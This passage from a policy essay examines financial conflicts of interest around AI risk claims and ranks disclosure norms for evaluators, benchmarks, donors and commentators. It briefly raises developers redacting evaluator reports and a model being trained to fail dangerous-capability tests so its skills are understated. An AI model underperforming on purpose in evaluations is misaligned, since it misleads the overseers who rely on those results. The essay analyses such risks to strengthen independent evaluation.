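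Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and separated two problems. Owning shares can bias an employee's beliefs, for instance by leading her to interpret an ambiguous safety test favorably. It can also lead her to make a bad decision even when her beliefs are correct, for instance if she knows a model is dangerous but supports its release because a delay would cost her $2 million.

Disclosing the shares helps mainly with the first problem, since readers can discount her claims but can't adjust for a warning she withholds. Refusing the shares would help with both, though Carlsmith pointed out that a cash salary also gives people a reason not to make trouble. He planned to accept the equity for now and keep reconsidering. He explained this more candidly than most people do in such statements, citing his own financial security and his family as well as charity.

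Another Anthropic employee thought the worry about shares was overdone, because friends, colleagues and the pleasure of being an insider distort people's judgment much more. The employee had never noticed the shares affecting a decision. Somebody replied that people often don't notice such effects, as research on bias also suggests. The argument about friends and colleagues is stronger, but because shares are much easier to give up than friends, it is a reason to worry about both kinds of influence.

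Companies could avoid the problem by paying staff in cash. Carlsmith asked whether they should do this for everyone or only for those who work on safety. If safety staff lost their shares without compensation, some good researchers would take jobs making models more capable instead.

### Promising the money to charity

Many Anthropic employees, like its co-founders, have promised to give away some of their shares. An employee who has made a binding pledge can't spend that money on herself. But she may care a great deal about the charity, which gets more if the share price rises.

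Anthropic's matching program increases this interest. The company has offered early employees three dollars for every dollar they pledge, on up to half of their equity. Later employees get one dollar for every dollar they pledge, on up to a quarter of their equity.

Suppose an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. She keeps $2 million, and her charities can expect $8 million, made up of her $2 million and a $6 million match from Anthropic. If the match is also in shares, a 10% fall in the price costs her $200,000 and her charities $800,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $400,000. The pledge halves her personal stake, but the total amount she might care about rises from $4 million to $10 million.

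Whether this biases her more or less depends on how she feels about the two kinds of loss. Someone who thinks her donations will save lives could find it harder to criticize Anthropic than someone who wants the money for a bigger house. The employee who defended keeping shares said they would want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if they owned none, because colleagues with similar aims would give away so much.

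A pledge is therefore worth disclosing alongside the shares, but it doesn't justify omitting them. The most useful disclosure would state how much the person has pledged, whether the pledge is binding, and whether the charity will sell the shares promptly, since the share price no longer affects the value of the gift once the charity has sold them.

### Economists

Economists are subject to written disclosure rules. The American Economic Association, which publishes some of the field's most prestigious journals, requires authors to name any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years. The rule also covers their partners and close relatives. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, has its own disclosure policy and publishes authors' statements. The statements from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who write together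 about the economics of AI, and from their colleague Catherine Tucker show how much discretion authors have.

Avi Goldfarb's statement opens with "I have no direct conflicts of interest," but a long list follows. He runs a consulting company that advises on AI strategy and has worked for Meta. He has given lectures, some of them paid, at Amazon, Microsoft and Netflix, and he holds shares in many technology companies. The list is good, and even dates his grants, so a reader can see that Google's was in 2009. The opening line is poor, because a busy reader might stop there.

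In a short statement, Ajay Agrawal discloses paid talks, consulting, book royalties and shares in unnamed technology companies. A longer statement on his website adds his board seats at Genpact, a listed business-services company, and Sanctuary, which develops humanoid robots. Both seats seem relevant to his writing about AI and jobs. The NBER put a dated copy of the longer statement on its page, so editing his website doesn't change what readers see there.

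Tucker lists 25 organizations she has consulted for, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and names her doctoral advisers' corporate jobs. She explains that standard disclosures are hard to find and leave people to report only the interests "they deem relevant," so it seemed simpler to publish everything.

Her statement gives no amounts, so readers can't tell a $2,000 job from a $200,000 one. It is also dated October 16, 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and the NBER was still displaying it as current in April 2025. An economist's ties to AI companies could have changed a lot in that time.

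### Journalists and podcasters

Reporters at large news organizations face the strictest rules in this group. *The New York Times*, for example, doesn't let its staff own shares in companies they regularly cover, a ban that is closer to the rule for auditors than to a disclosure rule.

Independent writers set their own disclosure policies. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tells readers in his coverage of AI that his partner works at Anthropic. This is a good disclosure because readers see it alongside the coverage, not only on an ethics page that few people visit. It also covers a relationship that many American rules would cover only if the couple were married. It would be better if he also said whether his partner owns Anthropic shares, which for many of the company's employees are now worth more than their salaries.

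Newton also hosts *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, with the reporter Kevin Roose. The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the hosts mention the lawsuit and Newton's partner when they discuss the companies. Podcasts can be better than essays at disclosing interests, because people tend to explain how they know each other. When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Aschenbrenner in June 2024, he introduced him as a friend, and they talked about Aschenbrenner's new fund, which the opening page of the essay leaves out. Listeners might not have learned that the two shared an office, which Roytburg mentions two years later.

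A newsroom can also have a conflict of interest even when none of its reporters does. OpenAI has paid many publishers, including News Corp, Vox Media and the owner of *The Atlantic*, to use their articles. *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, or roughly half of 1% of News Corp's revenue when it signed, but the same amount could keep a small publisher in business.

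Most publishers that have a deal with an AI company attach a sentence about it to relevant articles, but these notices seldom give the deal's value. Vox Media's notice about OpenAI omits it. Articles in Future Perfect, a section of Vox that covers AI risk, have carried a much better disclosure about a donor, which identifies the BEMC Foundation as a funder and the man behind it as an early investor in Anthropic. AEF-1's checklist for evaluators doesn't include this kind of link between a donor and his shares.

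It is hard to predict how a lawsuit would bias coverage. The *Times* benefits in court if people believe that chatbots are capable enough to reproduce its articles or replace its website, but angry editors might enjoy stories in which the same chatbots fail. The paper also licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, so it has been paid by one AI developer while suing another.

Donors can also fund individual reporters. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms and receives money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders invested early in Anthropic. If a fellow writes about Anthropic or its rivals, the article should disclose these ties, even if the donors never see a draft.

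### What skeptics and critics have at stake

People who think AI is overrated can also make money from their opinions. Yann LeCun argued for years that large language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company that is building a different kind of AI, and by the spring of 2026 it had raised about $1 billion. If investors come to share his view of language models, his company becomes more valuable. Like Aschenbrenner, he held his opinion before he had a financial stake in it. His stake is also easy to discover, because he often talks about the company.

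Authors and speakers have a smaller stake in any one claim. Gary Marcus sells books and a newsletter that criticize the AI industry. In 2025, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which calls AI overhyped, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls it potentially fatal. Either book would sell badly if its authors announced that they had changed their minds. Readers can see that someone has written a book, but they can't see speaking fees. A speaker who earns $30,000 from a trade association for a reassuring talk about jobs usually has to report the fee only to the tax authorities.

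Short sellers have the clearest interest in bad news. Some, including Hindenburg Research, bet against a company before publishing a critical report on it (Fortune, 2024). In August 2024 Hindenburg attacked two companies that had benefited from enthusiasm about AI, the server maker Super Micro and the software company iLearningEngines. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy that December. A special committee of Super Micro's board reported finding no evidence of misconduct by management. Hindenburg had the same interest in both cases, so knowing about it wouldn't have helped a reader decide which report to believe.

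Hunterbrook, which combines a newsroom with a hedge fund, provides a good model of disclosure, though not in a report on AI. Hunterbrook Media's *CAVA*, an investigation of a restaurant chain, discloses at the top that the fund is betting against the chain, owns shares in two competitors, and may change these positions at any time. This last condition limits the disclosure's usefulness, because the fund could close its bet an hour after publication while readers are still acting on the report.

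Even official filings can mislead readers about how much an investor has spent on a bet. In November 2025 Fortune reported that Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, had warned of an AI bubble and then bet against Nvidia and Palantir. His fund's quarterly filing showed a $912 million position against Palantir, but Burry replied that he had spent only $9.2 million. Both numbers were correct, because he had bought options and the rules require funds to report the value of the underlying shares. He closed his fund to outside investors that month and started a paid newsletter, so the public now depends mostly on what he chooses to reveal.

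Whether an AI advocacy group has to name its donors depends on its legal form. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, has to report its donors, who include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its sister organization, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that advertises the benefits of AI and doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, doesn't have to name its donors either, but Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given the group $20 million.

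### Betting on AI

Prediction markets let people bet on questions such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month. A contract typically pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

A bet can make a blogger more careful, because she loses money if she is wrong, but this depends on whether she plans to keep it. Suppose she pays $6,000 for 20,000 "yes" contracts at 30 cents each, then writes that the answer will be yes. If her post pushes the price to 40 cents, she can sell for a profit of $2,000, even if the answer turns out to be no. If she has to hold the contracts until the question resolves, she profits only if she is right, whether or not she persuades her readers. A blogger who discloses a bet should therefore also commit to holding it, or at least tell readers when she sells.

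The existing rules are mostly about inside information. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, forbids trading on confidential information about an event. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets. Neither company's rule would require the blogger to disclose her contracts, because she has no confidential information and is only giving her opinion.

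Public bets between two named people avoid most of these problems. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. Marcus will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $2,000 if he loses. Anyone can look up the amounts, terms and date, and neither man can publish a persuasive blog post and then sell his side of the bet.

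## Which disclosure norms would most improve evidence about AI risk?

Anyone can see who will pay if Marcus or Brundage loses their bet, how much, and when. Most claims about AI risk come with far less information about what the speaker could gain or lose. Seven norms might improve this:

- a short interest statement, with size bands and a fixed look-back period
- a statement of funding and data access with every benchmark
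- disclosure of a company's right to redact or approve an evaluator's report
- a ban on equity for evaluators, with a cooling-off period
- disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies
- a public, searchable register of interests
- pooled or levied funding for evaluations.

The equity ban and the pooled fund go further than disclosure, but they compete with the others for the same effort and goodwill.

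A disclosure norm is more valuable if readers can use the information disclosed, outsiders can detect violations, the burden on honest speakers is small, and evasion is difficult. It should also cover people who gain when others underestimate AI, since a developer that plays down a dangerous capability could do more harm than one that boasts.

### Statements published with the claim

A speaker would give a short statement of interests, listing her jobs, payments and job negotiations from the past 36 months and the AI shares she owns now. She would also say whether she gains if AI companies do well or badly. NeurIPS and the ICMJE form already use 36 months, so a researcher could reuse one statement. Four bands would be enough for the value of shares: under $10,000, $10,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million.

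Under a norm of disclosing financial interests alongside the claim itself, the opening page of *Situational Awareness* would have mentioned Aschenbrenner's investment firm in June 2024. Shumer's followers would have known about his stake in Glaive on the day he praised it. Investors would have known which way Shah was betting before software shares fell, instead of learning it two days after the essay appeared.

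None of these statements would have shown whether the claim was true, and the experiments on disclosure give little reason to expect readers to discount it by the right amount. The norm might do more good by deterring small consulting deals.

People could evade the norm by putting shares in a brother's name or writing that they "may" hold positions. Outsiders could rarely check private holdings. The norm would also miss many people who profit from low estimates of AI unless it covered short positions, shares in competitors, and income from books or speeches.

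A benchmark statement would identify who paid for the benchmark, who owns the questions, and who has seen the questions and answers. Readers would have learned about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath about a month sooner, and about its access to the answers about two months sooner. But Epoch AI's contract prohibited this disclosure, so the norm would have worked only if it had led Epoch to reject that term. Contributors need the same information before they start writing problems.

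On Chatbot Arena, a statement that covered private testing would have shown how many versions Meta had tried when Llama 4 joined the leaderboard.

A benchmark statement takes perhaps an afternoon to write. It is also fairly easy to check, because funders, contributors and the company's staff all know some of the terms, though a sponsor could still pay through an intermediary. The norm also covers understated capability, since a developer that has the questions from a test of dangerous skills could train its model to fail them.

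A norm on redaction and approval rights would have evaluators disclose whether a company could edit, delay, cut or block their report, what the company removed, and how much the conclusions relied on the removed material. METR already discloses most of this, so the norm would have added little to its November assessment of Anthropic. It would have more effect on evaluators that disclose less, and on the auditors that AI companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026.

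Two additions would make an evaluator's disclosure much more useful. The evaluator should say how many evaluations of the company's models it began and how many it published, since the company may have blocked publication of some. It should also list any evidence it asked for and didn't get. Otherwise a company could avoid redactions by withholding evidence from the evaluator.

Outsiders can't check what a company has redacted, but a regulator with the full report could. The norm would work equally well whether the company had deleted signs of danger or signs of weakness.

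### Rules about people and donors

A ban on AI shares would cost an evaluator's staff some money, but they could still own diversified funds. A cooling-off period could do more harm because it keeps experts out of the work, and how much more depends on its length. The hypothetical evaluator described earlier has twelve researchers, eight of whom left AI companies in the past four years. If they left at an even pace, a one-year cooling-off period would exclude only two of them, even if it also applied to researchers who had left the tested company's competitors.

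A one-year period would probably have covered Tom Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR. It would have covered the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic only if it also stopped people from joining a company soon after assessing it. Goodfire, another case Bak-Coleman raises, calls for a separate rule about who owns the evaluator.

Readers would learn little from these bans but would have fewer conflicts of interest to allow for. Outsiders can often check where somebody used to work, but they can't check whether that person has an unwritten promise of a job in two years.

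Under the donor norm, an evaluator would ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 10% of its income about their AI holdings, and publish the answers as ranges. Readers of Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI would then have learned that the couple behind Redwood's main funder had been early investors in Anthropic.

Existing disclosure statements tend to cover corporations better than rich individuals. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, says in its press releases that philanthropists fund it and that it doesn't take donations from corporations. This policy rules out a donation from OpenAI, but not one from a philanthropist with a large stake in an AI company. If evaluators asked donors to disclose their holdings, they could not easily verify the answers, and some donors would give elsewhere, or through other charities, to keep their holdings private.

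A public register would collect everyone's interests in one place and keep old entries, so readers could see what a person had declared when they made a claim. British members of Parliament must register most changes to their financial interests within 28 days, and anyone can read the register. For AI, a register could help readers who see only a short post or a news quotation.

But readers have to check a register, just as they would have had to check Cunningham's and Luke Hewitt's websites to find their ties to OpenAI. Some people would also leave ties out of a voluntary register, as Wayant and colleagues found that oncologists did. The register would be much more reliable if AI companies had to report what they paid outside researchers and commentators, as drug companies report payments to doctors.

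### A common fund

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie published the most detailed proposal for pooled funding in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Companies would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference.

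Spending has grown since then. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. The staff time in METR's November assessment cost about $265,000, by the earlier estimate, so $100 million would pay for that much staff time more than 370 times.

However, the formula could charge Amazon a lot for its data centers and Anthropic much less for the models it trains in them, because developers that rent their computing may have little capital spending of their own. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, sorts developers partly by their spending on AI development. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary on the bill, explains that this test applies regardless of how a company accounts for the money. A levy could use the same measure to avoid the problem.

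One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, to provide the fund's first money. If the companies also controlled the fund's board, they would choose their evaluators together instead of separately. An evaluator would then have little reason to favor one company over another, but it might still favor the industry, since all the companies could benefit from a finding that their models were safe.

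In the paper's main historical example, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. A fund that paid only for the audits would not have removed those fees, so a common fund for AI evaluation would also need to bar its evaluators from consulting for the companies they evaluate.

Pooled funding would make an evaluator such as Apollo Research less dependent on pleasing particular clients, and companies could no longer select a consulting firm such as Accenture to assess them. Pooled funding wouldn't have restored the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, because a fund can't give evaluators access or a right to publish. Tlaie works at SaferAI, which develops tools for assessing AI risk and might apply for money from the fund. Readers can infer this interest from the biography below the article.

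### The ranking

The table ranks the norms by how much they would probably improve public evidence on AI risk over the next year or two, allowing for their cost.

| Norm | What readers would learn | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to those who comply | Easiest way around it | Does it cover understated capability? | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Redaction and approval rights | How far the company controlled the report | Partly; a regulator with the full report could do more | Low | Withhold evidence from the evaluator | Yes | Evaluators, companies, legislators |
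| 2. Benchmark funding and data access | Who paid and who had the answers | Mostly | Low | Pay through an intermediary | Yes | Conferences, preprint sites, benchmark makers |
| 3. Pooled or levied funding | Who chose and paid the evaluator | Yes | High for companies | Limit access, or offer consulting work | Yes | Companies, or legislators through a levy |
| 4. Interest statement | The size and direction of the speaker's stake | Rarely, for private holdings | Low | Use vague wording or a relative's name | Only if it asks about short positions and competitors | Conferences, publishers, companies, individuals |
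| 5. No equity and a cooling-off period | Little, but there is less to allow for | Jobs often, shares rarely | High for some experts | Make unwritten job promises | Only if it covers competitors | Evaluators, legislators |
| 6. Donors' stakes | Whether major funders gain from a result | Rarely | Moderate, mostly for donors | Give through other charities | Yes | Evaluators, grantmakers, publishers |
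| 7. Public register | A person's interests over time | Only if companies report payments | Moderate, with the greatest loss of privacy | Don't join, or don't update it | Only if it asks the right questions | Professional bodies, legislators |

The benchmark statement is the only one of these norms with a well-documented case in which the public would have learned something important weeks earlier because of it. Ranking redaction rights above it is a judgment, based partly on the subject of METR's redacted report. That report dealt with how fast AI is speeding up AI research, which bears much more directly on risk than the mathematical ability FrontierMath measures. More reports of this kind are also likely now that companies have promised to hire auditors.

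Pooled funding is the hardest to rank. It would probably rank first if a law gave the fund's evaluators a right of access, because companies could no longer choose who tests them. It might rank near the bottom if companies could leave the fund whenever they disliked a finding. Its third place here assumes an arrangement somewhere between these two.

The interest statement ranks above the equity ban because it covers executives, investors and bloggers as well as evaluators, and it doesn't reduce the supply of experts. This is also a judgment, and the order should change if many more people become qualified to evaluate frontier models. Disclosing donors' stakes ranks low because a donor's stake probably puts less pressure on an evaluator than a fee does, although nobody has measured either effect in AI. A register ranks last only if it is voluntary.

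### What the law already requires

The White House accord is the most immediate test of these norms. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a self-regulatory approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set a date for hiring an auditor but none for the auditor to finish its work. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027.

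Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore assess controls it had helped design. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, as *Fortune* discloses above the article, and she could gain from stricter qualifications.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go much further. Under the July text:

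- Neither a large developer nor its auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't tie the auditor's pay to the results.
- The audit report would have to name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain how the auditor manages conflicts.
- A company that redacted the public version would have to describe and justify what it removed, and give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.
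- The largest developers, roughly five companies, would also need a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier could lose its license if a change compromised its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry."

The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This would prevent arrangements like the one METR accepted for Claude Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic could edit the text before anyone else saw it. The department could also review a redaction that officials considered too broad.

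The audit clause doesn't mention an auditor's past jobs or competitors' stakes in the auditor. The bill leaves the definition of a conflict for licensed verifiers to later regulations, so the department would decide whether Anthropic's investment in Goodfire counted. The government's own auditor would report to Congress each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

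Developers would also have to tell the department who owns them. Privately held developers would list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including anyone who had one in the past five years. For listed companies, the threshold would be 50%. Neither threshold would reveal much about donors, since 5% of a $1 trillion company is worth $50 billion.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two rival bills. The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Public funding would remove the developer's fee, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on auditing frontier developers. None of the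 three December bills has passed, and none would override stronger state laws, so a state could still adopt a stricter independence rule.

The European Union has some of the strictest wording on conflicts of interest. Under its AI Act, the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems must be independent of the provider, its competitors, and other operators with an economic interest in the system. These rules don't cover every outside test of a frontier model. The act also requires the independent experts who advise on general-purpose models to publicly declare their interests. A separate, voluntary code of practice sets out when developers who sign it need an outside assessment.

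Britain has no dedicated AI law. The staff of its AI Security Institute follow the general rules for civil servants, which don't apply to private evaluators.

### Two model statements

A disclosure can cover a lot in about 80 words. In this invented example, an evaluator called Larkspur has tested a model made by Corvid:

> Corvid paid Larkspur $400,000 for this evaluation, 8% of Larkspur's 2026 income. Corvid could delete trade secrets but not conclusions, and it deleted the data behind two of nine findings. Larkspur began three evaluations of Corvid models this year and has published two. The lead author worked at Corvid until May 2025 and owns no AI shares. One tester owns $10,000 to $100,000 of shares in Tern, a competitor. Larkspur's largest donor owns more than $1 million of Corvid shares.

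The tester couldn't have taken part if Larkspur had adopted an equity ban that covered competitors. The unpublished evaluation may be unfinished, but a reader would know to ask about it.

For a social media post, one sentence is enough:

> I work at Corvid, and I own more than $1 million of its shares.

The disclosure should appear in the post itself, not only in the author's profile. During a share offering, Corvid's lawyers might object to any mention of shares. An employee could then say only that she works at Corvid, and disclose any shares she holds when the restrictions end.

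### Objections

People should judge arguments on their merits, which is a good reason to require less disclosure of conflicts of interest when all the evidence is public. But readers can't judge a risk report on its merits if most of the evidence has been removed, so the evaluator's interests matter much more in that case.

Disclosure gives critics material, as METR's disclosures did for Gyges, and can invite personal attacks. The best protection is to ask everyone the same questions, so that a disclosure looks routine and a refusal to answer is easy to notice. Editors can also repeat FAccT's assurance that a disclosure doesn't indicate a bias.

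**Disclosure invades privacy.** Publishing the exact value of someone's shares could attract thieves. Reporting holdings in size bands reduces this risk, especially if the top band has no upper limit. A statement can refer to "a member of my household" without naming anyone, and a register can hide old entries from public view once they pass the look-back period. Some loss of privacy would remain, and it seems easier to justify for a person who leads a risk assessment than for an engineer who occasionally posts about her work.

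Insiders could keep speaking publicly if they had to disclose their interests, whereas a ban on speakers with conflicts would silence them. Anonymous whistleblowers are a harder case because a list of their jobs and shares could identify them. They could give the details to a journalist, who would tell readers only whether the source had a large financial stake. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill lets employees report incidents confidentially but doesn't protect them from losing their jobs. An employee who reported that her company had hidden its ties to an evaluator would need that protection too.

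The most serious objection is that disclosure could replace stronger remedies. A company could publish all its evaluators' conflicts and keep choosing those evaluators, and its staff might feel that they had dealt with the problem. This is less likely if disclosure has consequences, as on heart-guideline panels, where members with a relevant tie cannot vote. AEF-1's checklist would be much stronger if a "yes" to the employment question automatically barred the person concerned from writing the conclusions.

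### Replication, shared data and validity

Even perfect disclosure covers only the people behind a claim. Someone else has to repeat the work to check the result, as outsiders did with Reflection 70B and Epoch did with o3.

Replication requires access and sometimes legal protection. Participants in a 2024 workshop called for legal "safe harbors" so that researchers could test AI systems without fear of being sued (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). This protection would make it harder for developers to use the threat of a lawsuit to decide who checks their claims.

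Shared data can reveal flaws that a repeat test would miss. Anthropic's new models solved two problems about black holes, and a list of every problem they attempted would show how impressive that was. Medicine has a partial solution to this kind of selective reporting. Since 2005, ICMJE's member journals have generally required researchers to register a trial publicly before they enroll the first patient, which makes an unpublished trial easier to notice. AI developers and evaluators could register their main risk tests in the same way while keeping dangerous details private.

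A result can also be accurate and repeatable but fail to support the claim based on it. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest checking this in three steps. The reader first decides whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. The next steps are to state the claim precisely and to ask whether the evidence supports it.

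For the last step, they distinguish five kinds of validity. Suppose a developer says that its model can replace junior programmers because it solved 80% of 500 coding tasks:

| Kind of validity | Question | Problem with the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | No task involves working out what a customer wants |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard? | Nobody has compared them with programmers' performance at work |
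| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | The model may have seen similar problems in training |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | All the tasks come from public software projects |
| Consequential | What happens when people rely on the score? | An employer might fire people it still needs |

If tasks like these take up 40% of a junior programmer's week, the score is evidence that the model can do about a third of the job, whether or not the developer's staff own shares.

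The same questions apply to claims that a model can't do something, though readers of those claims also need to know how hard the testers tried.

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that developers state which claims their tests are meant to support before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare. But they describe their own scoring of the GPQA benchmark as subjective. Anyone who checks validity also has to use judgment, so they should disclose their interests too.
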